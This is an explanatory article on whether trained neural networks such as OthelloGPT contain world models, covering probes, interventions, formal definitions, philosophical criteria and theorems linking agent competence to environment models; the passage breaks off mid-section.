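# Whether trained neural networks contain world models, and what rules extracted from them can tell us

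## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights, and training changes those weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks, including the language models behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next item in a sequence. People who study the insides of such networks use *world model* to mean an internal representation that corresponds to the state of whatever produced the sequence, such as the board position behind a list of moves or the street map behind a list of turns. Researchers disagree about how often prediction alone produces world models, partly because they mean different things by the phrase.

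Much of the argument has centred on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called OthelloGPT on 20 million lists of moves from the game. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. They represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so the network started with no information about which squares are neighbours. After training, the move it ranked first was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The network cannot have done this by memorising whole games, because Othello has far too many. It may reconstruct the board from the moves and work out what is legal on it, or it may use many *heuristics*, narrow rules that each give the right answer in some situations and together cover nearly every position that comes up.

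Accuracy alone cannot show whether a network has a world model. That requires examining how the network produces its answers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table of move sequences could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, yet it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

The first question is whether a trained neural network represents the structure of its *domain*, meaning the system that generated the training data. The second is whether a readable description of what the network computes, such as a decision tree, a formula or an algorithm extracted from it, is a theory of the domain or only of the network. A description can be accurate about one but not the other. A decision tree might agree with OthelloGPT on every position (this agreement is the tree's *fidelity*) and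 so reproduce every mistake OthelloGPT makes about Othello. A rule might also be true of Othello in general although the network applies it only in one corner of the board.

Whether a trained network contains a world model matters for its behaviour in new situations. A computation that tracks the state of the system being modelled may still work there, while heuristics fitted to one body of data can fail when the correlations they rely on no longer hold. What extracted rules can tell us matters for science. Biologists already use the internals of trained networks to support claims about proteins and cells, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites several audits in which models of single cells often failed to beat simple baselines.

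### The rules of Othello

Othello is played by two people on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the opposing discs in every such line. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player who has a legal move must make one, and a player who has none forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

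The opening moves in *Rules and notation*, a chapter of an introductory book on Othello, show how discs change color. Black plays f5, which traps the white disc on e5 between black discs on d5 and f5, so e5 turns black. White replies f6, which traps e5 diagonally between white discs on d4 and f6, so e5 turns white again.

| Square | Start | After Black f5 | After White f6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | white | white | white |
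| e4 | black | black | black |
| d5 | black | black | black |
| e5 | white | **black** | **white** |
| f5 | empty | black | black |
| f6 | empty | empty | white |

The written record of this play is "f5, f6". It does not show that the disc on e5 has changed colour twice, but that disc's colour affects which moves are legal. After Black's f5, White has three legal replies: d6, f4 and f6. A program that added the new disc but missed the flip would reject f6 and wrongly allow c5, e3 and g5. A program could also get this one case right without tracking the board, by using the rule "after an opening f5, the legal replies are d6, f4 and f6". This rule is a very narrow heuristic, and it is an open question how many positions a large enough collection of somewhat more general heuristics could handle.

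Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, split the rules into three requirements: the square must be empty, the move must flank at least one opposing disc, and it must be that player's turn. A predictor can check the first with a simple tally of the input, because a square is occupied if it is one of the four in the centre or if its symbol has already appeared. To check the second, it needs the colours of the discs, which depend on the whole history of flips. Turns usually alternate, but OthelloGPT's data doesn't record forfeited turns, because all 60 symbols stand for squares and there is none for passing. Cao and colleagues also measure the total probability the network puts on illegal moves, which is less flattering than looking only at its first choice. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58.

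The *state* of a domain is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. In Othello, the state is the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is. A network could represent the state without having a general representation of how moves change it. "World model" therefore has a weaker sense that covers only the state and a stronger one that also includes how moves change it, which in Othello means the rule for flipping discs.

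### What is inside the network

Next-token prediction splits data into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words in a language model and single moves in OthelloGPT. For every partial sequence, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Li and colleagues generated their 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, so knowing which moves are legal helps a great deal in predicting these games, but skill at Othello does not.

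OthelloGPT is a *transformer*, the design that most language models use. It has eight layers, and at each position in the sequence it carries a vector of 512 numbers from one layer to the next. Within a layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions and a second step (the feed-forward block, or MLP) processes each position separately. The layer then adds its result to the vector it received. For the fifth layer, for example,

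*h*₅ = *h*₄ + *F*₅(*h*₄),

where *h*₄ is the vector after layer four and *F*₅ is everything layer five computes. This running sum is the *residual stream*. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare it to a communication channel: each layer reads from it and writes back by addition, so information can persist across many layers. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into scores for the next token. The numbers that arise along the way are the network's *activations*. They differ for every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

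A *neuron* is a single unit in a feed-forward block. Individual neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, not just one such as "black disc on e5". Researchers therefore tend to look for features as *directions*, which are weighted combinations of the numbers in the vector. The further the vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present.

A space of 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This is called *superposition*, and it works best when few of the features are active at once. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, so representing it takes at most 192 directions. These would fit in OthelloGPT's 512 dimensions without overlap, although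 training doesn't guarantee this arrangement. Ordinary text presumably involves far more features than any model has dimensions.

*Sparse autoencoders* are an attempt to undo superposition without deciding in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that takes an activation vector *x*, converts it into a much longer list of numbers *c*, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. Its training minimises

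‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*c*‖₁.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in *c*, which drives most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope that each remaining nonzero entry will match one feature a person can recognise.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* tests for a feature the researcher has chosen beforehand. To probe for the contents of square e5, the researcher runs many games through the trained network, records the activations at some layer, and labels each record with the true contents, which an ordinary Othello program can supply. The researcher then trains a small model to predict the label from the activations. A *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. Other probes add a layer or two of their own.

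The probe's simplicity matters because the list of moves determines the board position. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute the position from any activations that preserved the moves, so its success would not show that the network had computed it. Information therefore counts as *explicit* in a network only to the degree that a simple, fixed function can extract it from the activations and later computation uses it.

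Even a simple probe's score needs reference points. Garg uses a floor, which is the score available from some easy part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best score the full input allows. Garg trained transformers to pool the results of several studies of the same effect, then probed them for a measure of the studies' combined precision. The probe explained 64% of the variation in that measure on familiar data and 40% on data with a different balance of noise. The ceiling also fell, from 82% to 47%, while the floor rose from 1% to 9%. As a share of the distance between floor and ceiling, the probe's performance went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower raw score need not mean that the representation got worse. In Othello, the same reasoning would discount a probe that detects only which squares are occupied, since that information is easy to get from the tokens.

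A probe can also find information that doesn't affect the network's output, which van Duijn and colleagues call the causal gap. *Interventions* address this problem by changing the activations partway through the computation. In the position after Black's f5, for example, one could change the activations until a probe for e5 outputs white instead of black, then run the remaining layers. If those layers use the information, the predicted moves should no longer include f6 and should now include c5, e3 and g5. Li and colleagues ran similar tests.

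Another technique, *activation patching*, copies an activation from one run of the network into a second run on a different input. Suppose the first run gives the target answer a high probability and the second gives it a low one. The size of the effect is

(*P*patched − *P*second) / (*P*first − *P*second),

where each *P* is the probability of the target answer. A value near 1 means that the copied component was enough to restore the answer. Interventions are much stronger evidence than probes that a network uses a piece of information. They are still evidence about the cases tested, and a successful edit to one square is compatible with a network that relies on heuristics elsewhere.

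### Why researchers use games

All of these checks require the true board to compare against. For Othello, a short program can compute the correct position after any list of moves, and can also list the legal moves on a board that a researcher has edited. By contrast, nobody can write down the full state of affairs behind a newspaper article, so it is hard to test a claim that a language model represents it. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess and it still has too many possible games to memorise. They could also control the training data, and they trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games for comparison.

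Li and colleagues present Othello as a step towards natural language, but it is a small, fully specified game with unlimited data, so success on it may not generalize that far. Even within Othello, the evidence is mixed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) recounts that the early papers reported coherent features for the board, and later ones found the implied world model fragile.

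### Systems built as simulators

The phrase "world model" has an older and more common use in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. There it usually means a component that engineers build on purpose to predict what will happen next. The best-known example is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes a game-playing agent with three parts. The first compresses each video frame into a short code, the second predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action, and the third, the controller, chooses the action. In a car-racing game, a controller with only 867 parameters scored 906 on average using both other parts, compared with 632 when the controller had only the compressed frames. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller for a shooting game entirely inside a simulation generated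 by the second part, and it then worked in the real game.

The designers decided to include that simulator and where to put it, and training then supplied its contents. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg write that with systems of this type "there is no mystery involved". OthelloGPT is interesting because nobody assigned any part of the network to hold a board.

The term "world model" has several meanings. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls purpose-built predictors "explicit" world models and uses "implicit" for representations that form within a larger network. A board representation inside OthelloGPT would be implicit in this sense even if a linear probe could read it easily. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and even policies for choosing actions. Calling a component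 a world model also does not establish what it represents. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor is a trained network, so one can ask whether its activations represent the track and the car or only the regularities in the frames that were enough to predict the next one.

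## Criteria for saying that a network contains a world model

People can agree about every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention heated conversations in which it was unclear what anyone was arguing about. They proposed a definition in 2025 to give experimenters something testable. It concerns what is inside a network.

### The definition

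The definition starts with a *world* W, which is whatever produces the data. An *observation function* α maps the world to the network's input X. Within the network, *f*₁ maps the input to the activations Z at some intermediate point, and *f*₂ maps those activations to the output Y.

W —α→ X —*f*₁→ Z —*f*₂→ Y

A world model M is a simplified description of the world. Z contains M if there is a simple function φ₁ that gives M from the world, a simple function *g* that gives M from the activations, and the two agree:

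φ₁(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) for every *w* in W.

The table applies this to OthelloGPT and to the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network they had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The neuron predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time.

| Part | OthelloGPT | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | a game in progress, with its board | reviewers and their feelings |
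| α | writing down the moves | writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | the list of moves | the text of the review |
| Z | the activations after a chosen layer | the activations of the neurons |
| Y | a score for each possible next move | a prediction of the next character |
| M | the contents of the 64 squares | the writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | looking at the board | a person's judgement of the sentiment |
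| *g* | a linear probe | reading one neuron |

If *g* and φ₁ could be any functions, every network would qualify. One could pick an arbitrary *g*, call its results M, and define φ₁ as α followed by *f*₁ and then *g*. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which functions count as simple. They usually choose linear functions for *g*. The choice is harder for φ₁, because most worlds have no mathematical description. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest allowing functions that a person can readily understand, and they admit that this is vague. Whether φ₁ is simple also depends on how W is described. If W were only the list of moves, φ₁ would have to compute every flip and would no longer be simple.

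Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat an approximate match as evidence of a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour, because the network may combine a world model with heuristics.

### Conditions that rule out trivial cases

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can compute M from the input. In Othello, a probe for occupied squares fails this condition. A probe for disc colours should pass, because a weighted sum of the input symbols can't in general compute which discs have been flipped.

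Raw data can contain a surprising amount of structure. If one counts how often each pair of words appears close together, and compresses the table of counts with a standard linear method, a direction in the result may correspond to the relation between a country and its capital. A network that received such counts as input would not need to discover that relation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg raise the same doubt about reports that language models represent geography. The doubt seems weaker there, because a language model's input is a string of tokens. The token for "Warsaw" doesn't include those counts, so the network must have learned any such statistics in training.

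Their other example is Takens's theorem, a 1980 result about systems that change over time. Suppose that *n* numbers describe a system's state, a fixed smooth rule moves it from each step to the next, and an observer records only one number per step. Under mild conditions, windows of 2*n* + 1 successive records form a smoothly distorted copy of the full set of states. The state of a swinging pendulum is its angle and speed, so *n* is 2 and five successive angles are enough to determine it. If a network is trained to predict the next angle, it might be possible to recover the speed from its activations as well, but the network could produce this result just by copying its last five inputs forward.

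A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read M from the output either. A network trained to label the sentiment of reviews fails this condition for sentiment, because its output is the sentiment label. In OthelloGPT, a probe for whether f6 is legal would also fail, because the output scores already show whether it is. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training, as it often does elsewhere.

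A network could meet both conditions and never use M. For example, the first half of its activations might encode the board while the later layers use only the second half. M is *causal* if it determines some aspect A of the output. Formally, there must be a function φ₂ from M to A that agrees with what the later layers produce, and A must vary. For the sentiment neuron, A is the tone of the generated text. Radford and colleagues found that the network generated negative text when they held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

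M is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. The sentiment neuron isn't causally complete, because a review's tone doesn't determine its next letter. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think completeness is possible for small artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but unlikely for a system like ChatGPT.

Agreement between M and the output on ordinary inputs can't establish causality. Suppose the second half of the network with two halves holds the list of legal moves. The unused board in the first half would still match the output in every real game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore recommend checking the causal equation on activations that no real input produces, which in practice means editing the activations.

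Finally, a world model is *local* if it works only for some part of the world. One language model, tuned on descriptions of actions in a restricted setting, appeared to represent the state of that setting, but there was no evidence that this representation mattered for other text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that local models are the most one can hope for in general-purpose systems. A network that tracked the Othello board in the opening but relied on heuristics in the endgame would also have a local model.

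### How much a successful probe shows

Even a linear function can store a great deal of memorised information. For example, a lookup table for tic-tac-toe could list the legal moves after every sequence of moves, with one switch per sequence and exactly one switch on at a time. A linear probe of the switches could output the correct board every time by using a separate set of weights for each switch. All the information about boards would then be in the probe. Testing the probe on sequences left out of its training would reveal this, because training would never have set the weights for their switches.

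Testing a probe on held-out data protects less against memorisation when the data is language, because the same words recur. A probe for parts of speech can learn that "walk" is usually a verb and score well on new sentences without reading any grammar from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise in this way. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For a *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

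| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned random tags almost as well, so its high score is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and so to memorise its tag.

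However, random tags may be the wrong comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, whereas the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solution is to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on random tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

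A control can instead target one specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which left that shortcut as the only way to predict them. All 50 probes did better than their shuffled counterparts. This kind of control is more informative than a comparison with arbitrary labels, but the researcher has to think of the shortcut first.

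### What "explicit" can mean

If *g* must be simple, the information must be explicit in the activations. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Kirsh, describes computation as making implicit information explicit. The expression ∛125 determines the number 5, but someone has to calculate it, while the numeral 5 needs no calculation. For Kirsh, explicitness depends on how quickly a system can retrieve and use information. It comes in degrees and varies with the system, since a person who knows the cubes by heart hardly has to calculate ∛125. A list of Othello moves determines the colour of e5 implicitly, as ∛125 determines 5.

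Linear probes are a reasonable gauge of how easily a transformer can access information. Attention and feed-forward steps both begin by taking weighted sums of what they read from the residual stream, so the next layer can easily use anything a weighted sum can extract. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects that accounts based on ease of access blur the difference between information a system could access and information it is accessing now. Steiner instead calls a content explicit when a distinct physical structure with the function of carrying it is present. The structures for different contents may overlap, but not completely.

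By that standard, a board stored in superposition can be explicit. If the rule for flipping discs existed only in OthelloGPT's weights, it would not be explicit, because the same weights store many things at once. Extracting the rule would make it explicit to people but would not change the network.

Psychologists often use "explicit" in a third sense, for knowledge that a person can report. Steiner distinguishes this from explicit representation, because people can process information and act on it without being aware of it. OthelloGPT can output only moves, so reportability can't serve as a criterion for it. A language model can produce statements about a domain, but a correct statement doesn't show what computation produced it.

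### A structural match that the network exploits

A probe for one square tests only one fact. Many philosophers of mind instead look for a match between two patterns of relations, one inside the system and one in the world. The standard example is the rat brain, which has cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected to each other, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the rat's surroundings.

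Such matches are easy to find, because internal states can be paired with things outside the system in so many ways. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (Shea, 2014) concludes that a match can help determine what a system represents only if the system uses it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this idea to language models and divides "use" into two requirements.

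The first criterion is *causal sensitivity*, which requires later processing to respond to the internal relations. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues happen to mirror some relation in a person's environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron, so the hues represent nothing. The second criterion is *success relevance*, which requires the system to do better at its task when its internal relations match those in the world more closely. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The brain may well respond to those internal distances, but the asteroids do not help explain how the frog catches flies.

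Success relevance adds a requirement to the 2025 definition that the accuracy of M explain the accuracy of the output. The definition's causal condition only links M to the output.

This test is difficult to apply to text, because a language model might match the world only by matching the statistics of words. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and keep writing "Warsaw". A network that still answers "Warsaw" gets the capital wrong even though it correctly predicts the most likely next word. Williams argues that the network's training determines whether success means naming the true capital or predicting the likely word. Next-token prediction rewards probable words, while later tuning on human ratings can reward true answers.

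To find out which match a network exploits, Williams proposes adjusting its activations to fit the real relation more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics, and comparing how much each adjustment improves performance. This test works only where the real relation and the word statistics differ. "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Similarly, two Othello positions with different discs can have the same legal moves. In randomly played games, the next-move probabilities are then also the same, so a network could predict them perfectly at that point without distinguishing the two boards.

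Meeting these requirements wouldn't show that a network has a mind. Morgan (2014) argues in *Representations gone mental* that structural representations also occur in plants.

### Judging by behaviour instead

Some researchers think that a network's behaviour should decide whether it contains a world model. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan and assessed the street map implied by the routes the networks produced. One good reason for this approach is that it doesn't require choosing simple functions or guessing what M might be. A driver also needs directions that follow real streets, and an accurate map in the activations doesn't help if later layers use it incorrectly.

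Good behaviour does not prove that a network contains a world model, since a lookup table can behave perfectly without one. Poor behaviour does not prove that a network lacks one either. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that one of the Manhattan networks, which they call TaxiGPT, has a faithful map but sometimes loses track of its position on it. Behavioural tests are enough for deciding whether to rely on a network in situations like those tested, but they are a weaker basis for predicting what it will do elsewhere, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say is often what people most want to know.

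*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) raises the more radical objection that no internal representation has meaning by itself. A representation always leaves something out, and on this view only human practices of giving and assessing reasons determine which omissions are mistakes. This argument is about meaning, and experiments can still settle whether OthelloGPT's later layers use a representation of the board.

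### States without actions

The 2025 definition covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. It requires *g* to give the right board after each move, but it doesn't ask how the network gets from one board to the next. The stronger sense of "world model" needs a function *T* that takes a board and a move to the next board. One might try to test for it with the equation

*g*(*z*ₜ₊₁) = *T*(*g*(*z*ₜ), *a*ₜ),

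where *z*ₜ is the network's activations at step *t* and *a*ₜ is the move that follows. But if *g* is right about every board, the equation holds automatically, even for a network that reconstructs each board from the full list of moves. An intervention is more informative: edit the board represented at one step, then check whether the board represented at the next step changes as the rules require.

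Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar test on TaxiGPT, inserting the representation of one intersection and checking which intersection the network represented after a turn. They suggest asking about a network's "world modeling" instead of whether it *has* a world model. By "world modeling" they mean separate capacities for representing streets, tracking position and heading for a goal, and a network can be good at one of these and bad at another.

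## Theorems on when success requires a model of the environment

Researchers use probes and edits to examine one network at a time. A proof that some kind of task requires a model of the environment would show that every network that succeeds at it contains one, without anyone having to look inside. Researchers have proved several theorems of this kind since 1970. How much these theorems show about trained networks depends on their definitions of success and of a model.

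### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to events in a system. An event *s* and a response *r* together produce an outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). They define success as minimising the entropy of the outcomes, H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero when the same outcome always occurs. They prove that the simplest regulator that reaches the minimum has exactly one response to each event, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*.

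To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes answers the event *s* with a response that leads to *z*₁ and sometimes with one that leads to *z*₂. Moving probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. All its responses to *s* must therefore lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change that outcome.

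For example, let *s* and *r* each be 0, 1 or 2, and let *z* be the remainder when *r* + *s* is divided by 3. Answering 0 with 0, 1 with 2 and 2 with 1 keeps *z* at 0, so each event has its own response. If instead *z* equals *r*, the best regulator gives the same response every time, and *h* is a constant. This regulator still counts as a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, although it carries no information about the system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, which seems decisive against reading Conant and Ashby's title literally.

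Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. Trained networks are rarely exactly optimal, and training doesn't select the simplest solution. Training also doesn't usually minimise the entropy of outcomes, which is equally low for a heater that holds a room at 20°C and one that holds it at 50°C. Li and colleagues conclude that the theorem has little immediate use for neural networks.

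Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem with much weaker premises. If an agent can keep itself and its environment within some acceptable set of conditions, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently with what the agent senses. This generality means that the beliefs may be trivial and that they depend on the observer's choices as well as on the agent.

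### Causal models from adapting to change

A more demanding kind of success is to keep performing well when the environment changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes one decision, such as a prediction, that doesn't affect the environment. The environment consists of variables that cause one another. Someone may intervene by fixing a variable or altering its values, possibly at random, and the agent has a policy for each such intervention.

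If those policies are all optimal, one can work out from them which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for every variable that influences the agent's reward. The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether *Y* is 0 or 1, and *Y* is 1 with unknown probability *p*. An experimenter forces *Y* to be 1 with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it alone, so *Y* is 1 with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. An optimal agent switches its prediction from 0 to 1 when that probability reaches one half. If it switches at *q* = 0.2, *p* must be 0.375. Repeating the test with another variable *X* held at different values shows whether *X* affects *Y*.

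When an agent is slightly worse than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which a variable can change without affecting the best decision.

The theorem excludes agents whose actions change the environment that later determines their payoff. OthelloGPT isn't excluded, because its predictions don't affect the game. The theorem also assumes that the payoff is known and that the agent succeeds under a very large set of interventions. OthelloGPT was trained on one distribution of games, and low error on that distribution isn't enough to meet the intervention requirement.

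### Recovering probabilities from choices between goals

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem covers agents whose actions change their environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent always sees the current state. It also assumes that the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a* depends on nothing else and never changes. Richens and colleagues define a world model as these *transition probabilities*.

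The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomising. A goal is an ordered list of steps, such as "reach *s* and take action *a*, then arrive at *s*′", or a choice among several lists. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest list. The agent has *failure rate* δ if, for each goal of depth at most *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

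Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability *p* = 0.35, and an experimenter who doesn't know *p* wants to infer it from the robot's choices. The experimenter gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways: go left, then press the button 10 times and have the door open at most *k* times, or go right, then press it 10 times and have the door open more than *k* times. The first move is there only to show which alternative the robot has picked.

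| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.987 | right |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.914 | right |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.738 | right |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.486 | left |
| 4 | 0.751 | 0.249 | left |

An optimal robot switches to left at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the 10 attempts gives an estimate of 0.3 for *p*. The experimenter only needs to observe the robot's first move for each *k*, not the door.

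A less competent robot may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.1, it could still go right at *k* = 3, because 0.486 is more than 90% of 0.514, but not at *k* = 4. The estimate would therefore be 0.3 or 0.4. Even with a failure rate of 0.7, the robot would switch somewhere from *k* = 2 to *k* = 5, so the estimate would be between 0.2 and 0.5.

In general, if *p̂* is the estimate,

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

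Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first move adds one, so 10 attempts give a depth of 21. For the button, with a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is 0.16 with 10 attempts and 0.05 with 100. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√*n* + 1/*n*. The bound is less helpful for rare events, because an error that is small in absolute terms can be many times larger than *p*. For example, an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand transition as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

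Long goals are essential. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

The number of goals also affects whether success requires a model of the environment. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) examines how much a policy that is optimal for a single reward function reveals about an unknown environment, starting from a uniform distribution over possible environments. This distribution treats all actions alike, so with 20 states and 5 actions, each of the 5²⁰ possible policies is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which is optimal gives 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, of information about an environment whose transition function has 2,000 entries.

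Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments of this size. When the agents had 10,000 steps of experience, the procedure estimated the transition probabilities from their choices with an average error of about 0.03, even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. With only 500 steps, the error was 0.171 for short goals and 0.155 for the longest, so longer goals couldn't make up for the agents' lack of experience.

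But these agents estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that the designers built in. It isn't evidence that a network trained without such a component would acquire one.

### Recoverable from behaviour, but not necessarily readable

The procedure treats the agent as a black box, as query algorithms do when they extract an automaton from a network. It therefore works without access to the activations, and it avoids the concern that a probe learned the structure itself instead of finding it in the network. However, a positive result doesn't show how the agent represents the environment internally.

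Suppose the robot's controller were a table that listed the best first move for each of the goals above: right, right, right, left, left and so on. The procedure would extract 0.3 from this table, even though the number appears nowhere in it and the controller never uses such a number to choose a move. The number can be worked out only by comparing many entries. In a network, too, the comparison takes many runs with different goals, and no single set of activations has to contain *p*. The 2025 definition of a world model is stricter, because it requires a simple function that works on the activations from one run.

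Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also write that the activations of any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true only in the weak sense in which the table encodes 0.3. The theorem gives researchers some reason to look for a model inside a capable agent, but doesn't guarantee that a probe will find one.

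The procedure can also miss an accurate model. If an agent has one but plans badly, it would make poor choices, and the estimates would be poor too. A probe might still find the model.

### Objections and extensions

The main objection is to the assumption of a fixed failure rate on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed it on some deep enough goal. They conclude that real agents have accurate models only of parts of their environment. Their proof covers agents that choose actions based only on the current state, whereas Richens and colleagues also allow agents that remember the past. Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem also fixes a maximum depth and needs competence only on a small set of goals. The theorem therefore still holds, but the objection undercuts the idea that raising the depth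 indefinitely would recover the whole environment with unlimited accuracy.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. If the agent is competent on goals that isolate a transition, the error for that transition is at most

1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*p*(1 − *p*) / (1 − 2δ),

where *n* is now the number of attempts and δ is below one half. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often went round in circles. However, the test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, as a reference. Lu and colleagues also prove that this kind of check matters: when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour would look competent.

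Two other papers relax the assumption that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) requires a failure rate below one half. This limit makes sense because exactly one of the two alternatives in the button test will come true, so a robot that picked its first move by tossing a coin would succeed half the time. That is always at least half the best achievable rate, but we could learn nothing from the robot's choices.

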